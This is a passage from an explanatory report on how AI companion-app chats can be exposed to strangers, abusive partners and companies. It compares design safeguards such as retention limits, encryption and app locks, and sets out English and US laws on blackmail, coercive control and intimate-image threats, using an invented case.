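Some companions run as bots inside a messaging service. The developer may then receive a username that the person also uses with friends, as happened with the Discord names of a few MyLovely.AI users. A partner looking for something else could also see the companion in the person's list of conversations. These are inferences from how messaging services work, since neither tracker study tested such bots.

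Payments also create records outside the app. A bank statement may show the merchant's name, the date and a monthly charge, which a spouse can see if the account is joint. Buying through an app store may keep the merchant's name off the statement, but the store's receipt normally names the app. A user who deletes every chat still can't erase the charges from the bank's records.

A stranger would find a payment record harder to use, because it usually contains no conversation. It becomes more dangerous if the stranger also has the app's database and can match the two by account number.

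### Could advertising data lead to extortion?

The argument is that advertisers learn who uses AI companions, data brokers sell this information, and criminals use it for blackmail. Parts of this are well documented. Georgiou and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found 11 brokers willing to sell data about Americans' mental health, for as little as six cents a record. Some offered names and home addresses. Also in 2023, BetterHelp, an online therapy company, agreed to pay $7.8 million after US regulators accused it of sharing users' mental-health data with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies.

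An extortionist might therefore be able to buy sensitive data, which would meet the condition of access. But none of these studies traced a record from a companion app through an advertiser to a broker's list. Large advertising companies also have good reason to keep detailed profiles to themselves, because they make money by charging advertisers to reach people.

Identifying the user is an easier condition to meet. Android gives each phone an advertising ID that different apps can read, so a tracker can link someone's use of a companion app to their use of a shopping app on the same phone. Trackers can use a hashed email address to link activity across websites in a similar way. If a data broker also supplies a name, the extortionist does not have to work out who the user is.

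The harm varies much more. An advertising record might show only that Ruth opened Replika on Tuesday night. As with Ashley Madison, this could matter if she was hiding the app from her husband. The record would be almost useless for blackmailing someone whose friends already know about the app.

Advertising data usually fails to meet the last condition, a believable threat. An advertising profile contains no confession to quote, and a scammer can bluff without buying any data. Naming the right app would make the message more convincing, but it would not show that the sender had read the chats. Stolen conversations would be far more useful to a scammer, and app developers and their suppliers have leaked conversations directly.

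Session recordings are an exception because they can contain both the conversation and the user's name and email address. Someone who got into a developer's account with the analytics service that makes the recordings could steal enough to threaten individual users, without needing an advertiser or data broker.

None of these studies documents a case of extortion based on advertising data from a companion app. They examined data flows and policies, not victims, so they cannot rule it out. For now, the full route by which data would pass from an advertiser to a blackmailer is an inference.

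Advertising could reveal a user's interest in companion AI to a partner much more directly. If Ruth visits a companion site on the family laptop, advertisements for similar products may appear on other websites opened on it. Her husband could see them and start asking questions without having access to the data used to target them.

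## Which design safeguards work against whom

Most security features protect companion AI records from strangers but do much less against a partner who can unlock the user's phone. The measures that help most against a partner leave fewer chats to find. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on companion apps, so the judgements below rest on how each measure works and on studies of other products.

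### Keeping fewer chats

Suppose Ruth, the invented teacher, and Theo exchange 50 messages a day. After two years the company would have 36,500 messages. If it deleted each message after 30 days, it would have 1,500, about 4% of the total. A thief who copied the database once, as the Vastaamo hacker did, would get a month of Ruth's conversations instead of two years.

If the company also kept each nightly backup for 30 days, a thief who got into the backups could read messages up to 60 days old. That would double the number of exposed messages to 3,000, or about 8%.

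Ruth's husband could get round the limit by opening the app every 30 days. In 25 visits, he could read everything she wrote over two years. The limit would protect her much better if he opened the app only once.

A memory feature can preserve the most damaging facts after the chats have gone. If the messages average 20 words, two years of them contain 730,000 words. Thirty memory notes of 12 words each contain only 360 words, but they might include these:

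- Ruth teaches at Hillside Primary School.
- Ruth kissed a colleague and hasn't told her husband.
- Ruth plans to move to her sister's flat at half-term.

A stranger could use the notes about the school and the kiss to identify and threaten Ruth. Her husband could use the note about the flat to stop her from leaving. A 30-day limit that covered only chats would leave all three notes in place. The company could apply the limit to memories too, but then Theo would keep forgetting her sister's name, and many users would hate that. A less drastic option is to show users every note and let them delete it or set an expiry date.

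Deletion works only if it reaches every copy. A company can make this easier by encrypting each user's data with a separate key. Destroying the key makes all the company's copies of that user's records unreadable, including those in old backups. It does not affect a file the user exported, a partner's screenshots or a copy that a thief has already taken. A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright case against the company.

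A temporary chat disappears from the user's visible history when she closes it, and normally adds nothing to the chatbot's memory. The company may still keep a copy for a while. OpenAI, for example, has said it may keep ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days. Unlike most safeguards, temporary chats can therefore protect a user better from her husband than from a hacker. They fail if he is watching the screen or has put monitoring software on the phone. The user also has to remember to turn the setting on, and her companion wouldn't remember her from one night to the next.

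### Limiting what companies can read

An on-device model generates replies on the user's own phone or computer, so her messages don't have to go to a company. If they stay there, the developer has no chat log to leak, sell or hand over. One Reddit user in Azam and colleagues' study, worried about stored memories, asked whether anyone had found a safe platform that worked this way. But a phone can run only a much smaller model than a data centre, so the conversation is likely to be worse. The saved history also stays on the device, where a partner can open it, and an automatic backup may copy it elsewhere.

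With user-held keys, the company stores chats encrypted and only the user's devices can decrypt them, so a thief who copies the server gets unreadable text. But a chatbot's model normally needs the decrypted message to answer it. If the model runs on a server, the company or its supplier could copy the message at that moment. A user who loses her key may also lose every conversation.

Confidential computing makes it harder for a server's operator to read users' messages. The model runs inside a protected area of the server's hardware, which encrypts the data in memory. Before sending a message, the app checks a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running there. This check, called remote attestation, gives little assurance unless outside experts have inspected the software, since a program inside the protected area could still write messages to a log. Researchers with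 physical access to the server have also broken such protections.

If Ruth's husband unlocked her phone and opened the app, it would decrypt the chats for him, so he would not need to defeat any of these safeguards.

### Locking the account and the phone

Two-step login, which asks for a code as well as a password, can stop a stranger who finds a user's password in an old leak. A thief who copies the company's database avoids this check because he never uses the login page. A partner who has the user's phone can read the code.

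Many services now offer passkeys, which replace the password with a secret stored on the user's device. The user approves each login with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Passkeys make it much harder for a scammer to steal a login with a fake website, but anyone who can unlock the device may be able to use them.

*Session lists and login alerts* show which devices have opened an account, so they could tell Ruth that someone is reading her chats on another computer. Many do this poorly. In *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues examined 100 popular services and found that 29 gave users no way to tell one access from another. Another 61 described the device or its location, but in 41 of those the researchers could disguise where a login came from. In the earlier *Account Security Interfaces* (2023), Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues could hide or disguise logins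 on every service they investigated. A partner who uses Ruth's own phone may not need to disguise anything, because his visit looks like hers.

An ex-partner can also use an account's list of logins to track the victim, according to *Account Security Interfaces*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides. If Ruth's husband could still open her account after she left, he might see a login from a new town and learn where she had gone.

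An app lock asks for a PIN, face or fingerprint before opening an app, even if the phone is already unlocked. This could stop Ruth's husband if he picks up her phone while she is in the shower. It fails if he knows the PIN or has added his own fingerprint to the phone. *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, by Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, found that adding another person's fingerprint or face to a victim's device produced no clear notification.

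Google has a similar lock for activity logs, the records of what someone has searched for, watched or visited. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) criticises the company for leaving this extra check off by default and burying it in the settings for each log, and recommends making such a check mandatory. A companion app could require one for old chats and memories, so that an unlocked phone showed only the current conversation.

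Hidden chats do not appear in the normal conversation list. This protects against a casual look, but a suspicious partner may know that the feature exists and demand to see any hidden chats. A visible lock can prompt the same demand.

*Export limits.* An export lets a user copy her whole chat history so she can change products or save evidence. It also lets someone with a few minutes' access take years of chats. A company could ask for the password again, send the user a warning, and wait a day before preparing the file. The delay would give her time to cancel an export she hadn't requested, if she saw the warning. It would not stop screenshots, and it could delay a survivor who needed the file that night.

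### How the safeguards compare

The ratings below are inferences from how the measures work and from the studies above. "Partner" means an adversary who can use only the app's ordinary screens. "Organisations" means the app company, its suppliers and anyone who can legally demand data from them.

| Safeguard | Stranger | Partner | Organisations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Strong against a single theft | Partial | Partial | Memories and backups may outlast chats |
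| Real deletion | Strong before a theft | Partial | Strong | Exports, screenshots and court orders |
| Temporary chats | Partial | Strong after the chat closes | Partial | The company may keep a copy |
| On-device models | Strong | Weak | Strong | History remains on the device |
| User-held keys | Strong for stored chats | Weak | Partial | A server may read messages to answer them |
| Confidential computing | Strong during processing | None | Strong during processing | Hardware attacks and uninspected software |
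| Two-step login | Strong against stolen passwords | Weak | None | No help in a database leak |
| Session lists | Partial | Partial | None | Missing, confusing or disguised entries |
| App locks | None | Partial | None | Known PINs and coercion |
| Hidden chats | None | Partial | None | Discovery may provoke suspicion |
| Export limits | Partial | Partial | None | Screenshots, and delays for survivors |

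Confidential computing and user-held keys are much stronger together, because the first protects a message while the model processes it and the second protects it afterwards. A company could also make the record less useful to a partner by keeping chats only briefly and putting an extra lock on old ones. Even then, a user whose husband stands over her and demands the phone would have little protection unless she had already removed the chats.

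### Testing a product for abuse

Ordinary usability testing asks whether customers can find a feature and make it work. Abusability testing asks how somebody could use the same feature to hurt them. Daffalla and colleagues' framework divides this into six stages, which a companion company could apply to its export button as follows:

1. *Identify the threat.* Ruth's husband knows her PIN, can hold her phone for ten minutes and wants a copy of her chats.
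2. *List what the product does.* Testers use the app as ordinary customers and record every screen that displays, searches, copies or sends a conversation.
3. *Suggest possible abuses.* They suspect that he could request an export without Ruth finding out.
4. *Write a test.* The script covers his attempt, whether Ruth could notice it, and what she could do afterwards.
5. *Run it.* An analyst plays both the husband and Ruth.
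6. *Describe the result as a short scenario.* The product team can then see who would get hurt and how.

The fourth stage matters because blocking every misuse may be impossible. A product that can't stop the husband might still warn Ruth and let her cancel the export.

The framework builds on *The Digital-Safety Risks of Financial Technologies for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, an earlier audit of 13 banking apps and 17 payment apps by Bellini, Lee and colleagues. Daffalla's team applied their framework to 19 services that support passkeys and tested seven kinds of abuse. Three gave the abuser access to an account, two locked the victim out, and two used false information to mislead or harass her. The great majority of the attempts succeeded. On three services, the researchers could gain lasting access that a victim could neither detect nor revoke. The tests show that these abuses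 are possible but did not measure how often partners commit them. The researchers warn that the framework may work less well for attacks that exploit software flaws.

Regulators and technologists have started to recommend this kind of testing. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, expects companies to do it before they release a new service or feature (*Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms*, 2025). McGlynn and colleagues describe the guidance as voluntary and support making it mandatory. In its February 2025 draft, Ofcom suggested repeating the tests periodically, even without a major change to the product, and working with people who understand perpetrators. Celi (2024) makes a related case in a draft for engineers who design internet protocols, pointing out that an intimate partner may have access to the victim's devices, home network and accounts all at once.

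*Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) is the most practical guide for product teams and one of the oldest. It gives checklists under five headings: diversity, privacy and choice, security and data, gaslighting (manipulating someone into doubting their own memory), and technical ability. The team worked at IBM and says it did not specialise in domestic abuse. The guide's examples are fictional but draw on discussions with victims and experts. One small suggestion is to rename an "Advanced Settings" button "More Options", so that a less confident user is more likely to press it.

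### Alerts, shared plans and password resets

A login alert helps only if Ruth receives it and her husband doesn't. If he reads her email, he could delete a warning about his own login, or learn from an alert that she had signed in on a new phone he didn't know about.

Burne James and colleagues recommend telling all users of a shared device when somebody gains access to it or changes it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a victim's need for privacy, and suggest letting users decide what others will see. For a companion app, that could mean letting a user choose where alerts go and warning her before she does something that triggers one. The app should also keep a login record that nobody can clear from inside the account. An abusive partner who got into the account before she did could still change the alert settings.

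*Shared plans.* If Ruth's husband pays for a family subscription, he should be able to see the bill but not her chats, memories or hours of use. In an example from the IBM guide, a shared shopping app notifies Alex's abusive partner that he has bought clothes, and she then restricts his money. The guide suggests warning Alex before he pays. A companion app could tell Ruth what the account owner will learn if she joins, buys something or leaves. She should also be able to move her account to another plan without her husband's approval, though he may notice the change in the bill.

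Most services send password reset links to an email address or phone number. If a woman's husband controls either one, he may be able to use a reset to lock her out of her account. Security questions offer little more protection, since he will often know the answers. Ofcom's draft therefore paired stronger login checks with a reliable way to recover an account after a hack or lockout.

A password reset should also cover every other way into the account. The app could show Ruth the recovery addresses, signed-in devices and passkeys on one page, and let her choose which to remove. If a new password left her husband's phone signed in, she might think she had shut him out when he could still read everything.

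### Safety tools on phones and online accounts

Apple's Safety Check, developed with organisations that support domestic violence survivors, brings many of an iPhone's sharing settings together. The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *Apple Safety Check; How It Works* explains that survivors can use it to see what they share and with whom, and to look for changed permissions or unfamiliar apps. Its emergency reset signs the user out of iCloud on other devices, according to MacStories' *Safety Check Lets Victims of Domestic or Intimate Partner Violence Reset Privacy*.

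Signing out of iCloud might not remove a husband's access to a companion app that has its own login, so his wife would still have to check that account separately. An emergency reset could also alert him, because his access would suddenly stop.

A lab study of different tools suggests how easily people can miss a step when removing an intruder from an account. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to secure accounts on Google, LinkedIn and PayPal. In the scenario, someone who had briefly known the victim's password had added a passkey and was still signed in. To shut the intruder out, participants had to remove the passkey, change the password and end the intruder's session. Nobody did all of this without help.

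Some participants stopped after using Google's Security Checkup, which didn't cover passkeys. Others thought changing the password had also removed the passkey. A few removed every passkey and signed everyone out, including the account's owner. Seven of the 31 participants were consultants at a clinic that helps survivors with technology abuse, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. A frightened person who has to finish before her husband gets home would probably find the task harder.

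Phones can warn people that an unknown Bluetooth tracker is travelling with them, but the warnings are slow. In the tests for *AirCatch* (2026), they took at least half an hour and sometimes more than an hour. Warnings usually came sooner at night, and a separate app, AirGuard, was consistently faster than Apple's and Google's systems. When trackers were designed to avoid detection, warnings came after long delays or not at all.

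To find a hidden Tile tracking tag, a stalking victim has to start a scan herself. The scan lasts about ten minutes and stops if she moves to another screen, according to *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025). It also does not detect tags in Tile's anti-theft mode. Tile accepted this gap deliberately, because a scan that revealed those tags to victims would also reveal them to thieves.

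Login alerts on companion apps would have the same timing problem. Ruth's husband needs only a few minutes to photograph the worst of her messages, so she could learn what had happened from an alert an hour later but could not prevent it.

### When one safeguard creates another danger

*Deletion can destroy evidence.* Automatically deleting records after 30 days would erase Ruth's account of an assault long before a court heard the case, and a delete button would let her husband erase it immediately. But if the company kept every record as possible evidence, he would have more to read.

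The best compromise is probably to delete chats by default and let the user save particular entries elsewhere. The app could send a dated copy to an advocate or trusted friend the user has chosen in advance, but it must not show the recipient's name on the main screen. A waiting period before bulk deletion could also protect evidence from an abusive partner, but it would delay a survivor who needed her chats gone immediately. The company could let users decide at setup whether to have a waiting period, though few would know then whether a partner was more likely to delete their chats or read them.

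Phones might also be able to record an abuser's intrusion. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) describes an experimental system, AID, which tries to detect who is using a phone and what they are doing. Before designing it, the researchers interviewed five academics, two of whom had expertise in partner violence. The paper is a feasibility study, so it does not establish that a survivor could rely on AID. An abuser who found the system on the phone might demand that the survivor remove it.

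An abuser may turn violent if a changed password locks him out, so Burne James and colleagues recommend giving victims the means to manage their own risk instead of deciding for them. In their example, a setting that notifies a user when someone changes her account is empowering, while automatically reporting the abuse to police is controlling.

It is fair to criticize a company for knowingly leaving an intruder signed in when he is a stranger, and in most hacking cases the company should block him at once. But it may not know whether the intruder is a stranger or someone close to the user. A reasonable approach is to block logins that look like stranger attacks, but ask the user before removing a device that has been part of the account for a long time, and warn her that the other person may notice the removal. A woman whose husband has access to her account could then leave it alone while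 she talks to an advocate from a phone he has never handled.

*Crisis detection may require reading chats.* A company that can't read messages may not notice that a user is planning suicide, and it can't report a threat against another person. OpenAI could tell the FBI about the Florida man who described plans to murder his former girlfriend only because it had access to his chats.

Software on the phone, or inside a confidential-computing system, could check chats for signs of a crisis without sending them to staff, then show a helpline number or suggest calling a friend. This would preserve more privacy, but nobody at the company could correct a false alarm or call for help if the user ignored the suggestion. A smaller model on a phone might also miss warning signs that a larger one would catch.

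Human review might save some lives, but it would require another readable copy of some users' most sensitive messages, and people who knew about it might stop confiding. A company that allows review could limit it to messages suggesting immediate danger, keep those copies only briefly, and tell users about the review before they start talking. Companies should also keep helpline messages out of lock-screen notifications, where an abusive partner might read them.

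### Products with stronger privacy

Several general chatbots offer much stronger privacy than an ordinary companion app, at least against strangers and the company running the chatbot. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched Lumo in July 2025. Lumo encrypts saved chats so that Proton can't read them, but its servers still have to decrypt each message to answer it. Confer, from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, addresses that weakness by combining user-held keys with confidential computing.

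DuckDuckGo designed Duck.ai to keep chat history on the user's device and to hide the user's IP address from the companies whose models answer. Those companies still receive the messages, which could identify a user who names her school. Duck.ai was one of the three websites where Jazlan and colleagues found no sharing with third parties, but they tested for trackers and could not see what happened on its servers.

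A technically confident user can also run an openly available model on her own computer and write a character for it. This gives her the most control over where the chats go, but she has to install and maintain the software and make her own backups. The model may run slowly on an older laptop.

Users give up some quality for this privacy. Lumo and Confer rely on openly available models, which tend to lag some months behind the best commercial ones. None of the three services is mainly a companion, so a Replika user who switched would lose the animated figure, the familiar personality and perhaps years of shared history. If she lost her encryption key, the company might not be able to restore her chats.

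Ruth's husband could still read her saved conversations on any of these products if he had her unlocked phone and the app had no separate lock. If she were worried mainly about him, an ordinary chatbot's temporary mode might protect her better than an encrypted service that kept every conversation, because he would find nothing in the history, although the company might keep a copy for a month.

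## Laws against the person who threatens or spies

Suppose Ruth, the invented teacher, has left her husband and asked a court for custody of their children. He opens her companion account, reads what she told Theo about kissing a colleague, and says he will send the chats to her head teacher unless she drops the claim. Several criminal laws cover parts of this conduct. But English blackmail law concerns money and property, and intimate-image laws concern pictures, so a threat to expose text unless the victim obeys can fall outside both.

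### Blackmail and demands for obedience

In England and Wales, the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces (threats), made in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to reinforce it. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

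Ruth's husband may sincerely think the children should live with him, but he would struggle to persuade a jury that he thought exposing her private chats was a proper way to achieve it. The prosecution would find it harder to prove that he intended to make a gain or cause a loss, which the Act limits to money and other property. He can demand anything of Ruth and still commit blackmail, as long as he intends such a gain or loss. A prosecutor could argue that he wanted to avoid paying child maintenance, because keeping money he already has counts as a gain. If he only wanted the children, or wanted Ruth to come home, a blackmail charge would probably fail.

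Other countries have copied this limit. The Irish Statute Book's *Blackmail, extortion and demanding money with menaces* contains the same gain-or-loss test. In Hong Kong, the gain or loss should concern money or other property, according to the legal information site CLIC.

New York's coercion law fits Ruth's case much better. It covers someone who threatens to expose a secret to stop another person from doing something she has a legal right to do, such as bringing a custody claim. If Ruth refused to give in, the man threatening her would be guilty only of attempted coercion. California's extortion law covers demands for property or "other consideration", meaning anything of value, and specifically includes sexual conduct and intimate images. US federal law covers threats to someone's reputation, sent across state or national borders, to extort money or another "thing of value". It is debatable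 whether a dropped custody claim counts as a "thing of value".

The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, also lists a threatening communications offence under the Online Safety Act 2023. The offence covers threats of serious financial loss as well as violence, so it might apply if Ruth could lose her job over the chats. A court might also treat pressure on someone to abandon a case as contempt.

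### Opening the account

Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, Ruth's husband commits an offence if he makes a computer do something to get at data he knows he has no authority to see. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance says that merely reading what is on a screen is not covered. If Ruth left a chat open on the kitchen table, he could read the visible lines without committing this offence, but he might commit it by scrolling up.

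A shared password makes the case harder to prove but doesn't defeat it. Access is unauthorised if he has no right to control access to the account and no consent from someone who does. *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a guide by the law firm JD Spicer, explains that when a couple have long shared a password, the court has to decide from the evidence whether the permission continued after the relationship ended. The prosecution must also show that he knew he no longer had permission, since carelessness is not enough. A text from Ruth telling him to stay out of her account would help prove that he knew.

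*Computer Misuse as a Facilitator of Domestic Abuse* (Sugiura, Blackbourn and colleagues, 2021), a study funded by the UK Home Office, drew on 146 cases from the media and interviews with domestic abuse service providers. It found that many couples held joint accounts, and an abuser who opened one would commit no offence. Other abusers had demanded passwords as proof of love. One unlocked his partner's phone by pressing her thumb to it while she slept, and he could hardly claim that she had consented.

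The same difficulty arises with a listening wristband registered to Ruth's husband. He would read the transcripts through his own login, so a law against unauthorised access might not apply.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also forbids unauthorised access, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who is entitled to open a file doesn't break this law just by opening it for an improper purpose. If Ruth had given her husband standing permission to use the account, his plan to threaten her would not make his access a federal hacking crime.

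English law has a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, for gaining unauthorised access in order to commit certain other crimes. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of someone who opens sensitive files to blackmail the person the files are about. If blackmail did not apply because no money was involved, coercive control might count as the intended crime, since its maximum sentence is long enough.

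Gareth Crosskey's case resembles Ruth's. At 19, he got into the Facebook account of an actress's stepfather, who was also her manager. Crosskey told the stepfather that he had access to the actress's private emails and invited him to discuss what would prevent further damage. Crosskey pleaded guilty to computer misuse offences, and the Court of Appeal cut his sentence from 12 months to eight.

### Coercive control and stalking

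Coercive control is probably the best description of what Ruth's husband is doing. The offence in the *Serious Crime Act 2015* has four elements:

- He repeatedly or continuously behaves in a controlling or coercive way.
- He and Ruth are "personally connected", for example by a present or past marriage.
- His behaviour has a serious effect on her.
- He knows, or ought to know, that it will.

The effect on Ruth is serious if she fears violence on at least two occasions, or if she suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her daily life. One threat would not be enough, but the acts can be of different kinds. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* lists using spyware, threatening to publish private information, and disclosing someone's sexual orientation or HIV status. It also warns prosecutors about people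 who keep going back to court to control a former partner.

This offence need not involve money or pictures. It also covers separated couples who live apart, but only for behaviour since 5 April 2023, when an amendment took effect. But if Ruth's husband had read her chats for a year without her ever noticing, it would be hard to prove that the reading itself had affected her.

Prosecutors may charge stalking instead because its most serious form carries up to ten years in prison, compared with five for coercive control. They would have to prove at least two incidents that amounted to stalking, with a similar effect on Ruth. The Crown Prosecution Service tells them to consider stalking first and says that monitoring someone's social media may count as both crimes.

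US federal stalking law also requires a course of conduct. The stalker must intend to injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to watch them for one of those purposes, and must cause substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of serious injury. Most US states have no separate crime of coercive control. Ireland does, and it also criminalises sending a threatening message with intent to cause harm, whether or not pictures are involved.

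Laws on recording matter less here because Ruth typed the chats herself. US federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one party consents, while California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. If Ruth's husband hid a microphone in her kitchen, he could break both laws. If Ruth used her wristband to record a talk with her sister, federal law would probably allow it, but in California her sister would have to agree too. England has no general crime of secretly recording a conversation, though doing it repeatedly could be part of stalking or coercive control.

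### Intimate-image laws and AI-made pictures

If Ruth had sent Theo a nude selfie, her husband's threat would fit a more specific offence. *Sharing or threatening to share intimate photograph or film*, a section of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, makes it a crime for someone to threaten to share such a picture if he intends the victim, or someone who knows her, to fear that he will carry out the threat. It is also a crime if he is reckless about causing that fear. The prosecution does not have to prove that the husband wanted money or that the picture exists. The maximum sentence is two years.

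The offence does not cover text. It does not cover a screenshot of Ruth's erotic messages either, because the image does not show her in an "intimate state", which the Act defines by nudity, sexual acts and using the toilet. A realistic AI nude of Ruth counts as a photograph, because the definition includes computer-made images that look like photographs. Creating such a picture of an adult without consent has been a separate offence since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

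Scotland's law, as first enacted, is narrower. *Interpretation of section 2* requires a photograph or film to have been "originally captured" by photography or recording, though it may have been altered since. A picture made entirely by AI therefore appears to fall outside the law.

The Take It Down Act became law in the United States on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions applied immediately, as *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog explains, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing images. The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers threats meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. A demand that Ruth give up custody would qualify, but only if the threat is to publish a "visual depiction". An AI-made image counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one.

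| What the husband threatens to release | England and Wales image law | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic text, including screenshots | Not covered | Not covered |
| Audio of a sexual voice call | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ruth's nude selfie | Covered | Covered if he threatens to publish it online |
| A realistic AI nude of Ruth | Covered | Covered if he threatens to publish it online |
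| An obvious cartoon of Ruth | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| An AI nude of Theo, who does not exist | Not covered | Not covered |

Even if the material included a nude selfie, the US law might not cover Ruth's case, because her husband is threatening to send it to only one person. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the statute does not define "publish", so a court might decide that a private email to a head teacher is not publication. English law avoids this problem because showing a picture to one other person counts as sharing it.

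The US law also exempts reasonable, good-faith disclosures in court filings. Ruth's husband might try to use this exemption by attaching the picture to his custody papers, but his earlier threat would be strong evidence of bad faith.

### Can a court make him delete the chats?

A protective order can stop some abuse without a criminal conviction. According to Solicitors Journal, Ruth could ask a civil court in England for an urgent injunction against publication, based on misuse of private information and harassment. Unlike the image offences, this remedy can cover text. A court can also order a person who wrongfully took private material to hand it over or destroy it, though Ruth may have to pay a lawyer to get such an order.

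A stalking protection order can require actions as well as prohibit them, so a court could in principle order Ruth's husband to surrender a device or delete copied chats. At present, a court can make one only if the police apply. The law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, says courts will also be able to make these orders after a conviction or acquittal, once the change takes effect. It adds that a restraining order, the usual alternative at that stage, may not allow the same requirements to act.

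The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates image deletion orders. After convicting someone of an intimate-image offence, a court will be able to order him to put the images beyond use, along with other intimate pictures of the same victim. He would not have to delete anything irrecoverably until the time for an appeal had passed. If he disobeyed the order, he could go to prison for up to five years. The orders cover only photographs and film, so they would not apply to Ruth's chats.

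It is unclear whether courts can use these orders yet. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says the Act takes effect on 29 June 2026, but the official legislation website lists the section on deletion orders as not yet in force. The website is the better authority, though it can be slow to record changes. Courts can already take devices from some offenders. Inner Temple Library's *Non consensual intimate images set to be seized from abusers* (2025) records a Crown Prosecution Service announcement in March 2025 that people who share intimate images without consent could expect to forfeit the devices they used.

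The closest example of an order about private writing comes from California. In *In re Marriage of Evilsizor and Sweeney* (2015), a husband had copied the contents of his wife's phones and disclosed some of them in their divorce case. An appeal court upheld a domestic violence restraining order that stopped him from using or disclosing the material without the court's permission, and rejected his argument that this violated his right to free speech. A similar order could stop Ruth's husband from using or disclosing her chats, but it could not undo their disclosure to her head teacher, and she might never know whether he had kept a copy on another device.

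### Action against stalkerware makers

Governments can also pursue the companies that help people spy. US federal law prohibits making, selling or advertising devices designed mainly for secretly intercepting communications. In 2014 the maker of StealthGenie, a phone-monitoring app, pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. Bryan Fleming, founder of the stalkerware company pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to federal charges in January 2026. Prosecutions more than a decade apart are unlikely to deter many sellers.

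US consumer regulators have also used civil powers. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company behind SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business and ordered them to delete the data they had secretly collected. Such orders can protect many victims at once, including those who don't know they are being watched.

The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program intending it for unauthorised access, or believing someone is likely to use it that way. Prosecutors have to consider whether a product is widely sold through legitimate channels and has legitimate uses. A family location app would easily meet both criteria. Ruth's husband would need no special program to open her companion account with her password.

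### What police and prosecutors do in practice

The best recent figures on police action cover intimate images. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, by the domestic abuse charity Refuge, uses records requested from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, of which 27 replied in time. Those 27 forces recorded 2,347 threats to share intimate images between July 2021 and February 2026, about a fifth of the intimate-image offences in the data.

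Recorded threats rose by 344% between 2021–22 and 2024–25. The offence was new in June 2021, so some of the increase probably came from victims and police learning about it. Refuge also reports that charging rates fell. Its specialist technology team has not supported any survivor whose abuser was convicted of making such a threat, although survivors had reported threats to the police. That is a poor result given that the team handles hundreds of referrals a year, though abusers in cases it did not handle may have been convicted.

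The Crown Prosecution Service's *‘Revenge porn’ victims are often stalked and harassed by ex-partners* reports that prosecutors charged 825 suspects with disclosing or threatening to disclose private sexual images between April 2020 and June 2022. In a random sample of 50 cases, 46 involved former partners and three involved current ones. The sample includes only cases that reached prosecutors, so it can't show how often strangers commit the same crime and are never found.

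Many victims of spying don't go to the police. Worldcrunch reports that in a UK poll for Refuge, fewer than one in three people said they would report certain kinds of digital coercion, such as a partner demanding access to their phone. A service provider interviewed by Sugiura and colleagues described a woman whose former husband used her food-delivery account to find her address. He could then ask whether she had enjoyed her pizza, which would terrify her but sound trivial to a police officer.

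Refuge wants mandatory police training on intimate-image abuse, and Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* argues that officers should treat a threat to share a picture as a likely sign of coercive control. Ruth's case involves no nude photograph, but an officer who asked about the rest of the marriage might find the repeated logins, the threats and the pressure over custody.

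Evidence can be hard to preserve safely. The Crown Prosecution Service lists a victim's diary and device logs among the material that could prove coercive control, and suggests that police advise victims to keep records even in cases that don't lead to charges. It also warns that a diary could put the victim at risk if the suspect found it. Ruth's companion chats could serve as such a diary, but her husband has already opened them.

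None of these figures includes threats over companion chats. How police would respond to Ruth can therefore only be inferred from how they handle images, which, unlike chats, have a specific offence.

### Offenders in other countries

A stranger who blackmails Ruth from abroad can commit a crime under English law. An English court can try a blackmail case if any event the prosecution must prove happened in England or Wales, a rule the Court of Appeal considered in *R v Pogmore* (The National Archives). Unlike Ruth's husband, a stranger would usually want money, which would meet the gain-or-loss test.

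The Computer Misuse Act is narrower because it requires a significant link with the country, such as the offender or the computer holding the data being there. If a criminal in Lagos opened Ruth's account on a server in Virginia, neither would be in England. A prosecution might still be possible, because Crown Prosecution Service guidance suggests that a target in England could be enough. The offence of coercive control can also cover acts abroad, particularly by UK nationals, which would help Ruth if her husband moved to Spain and kept threatening her.

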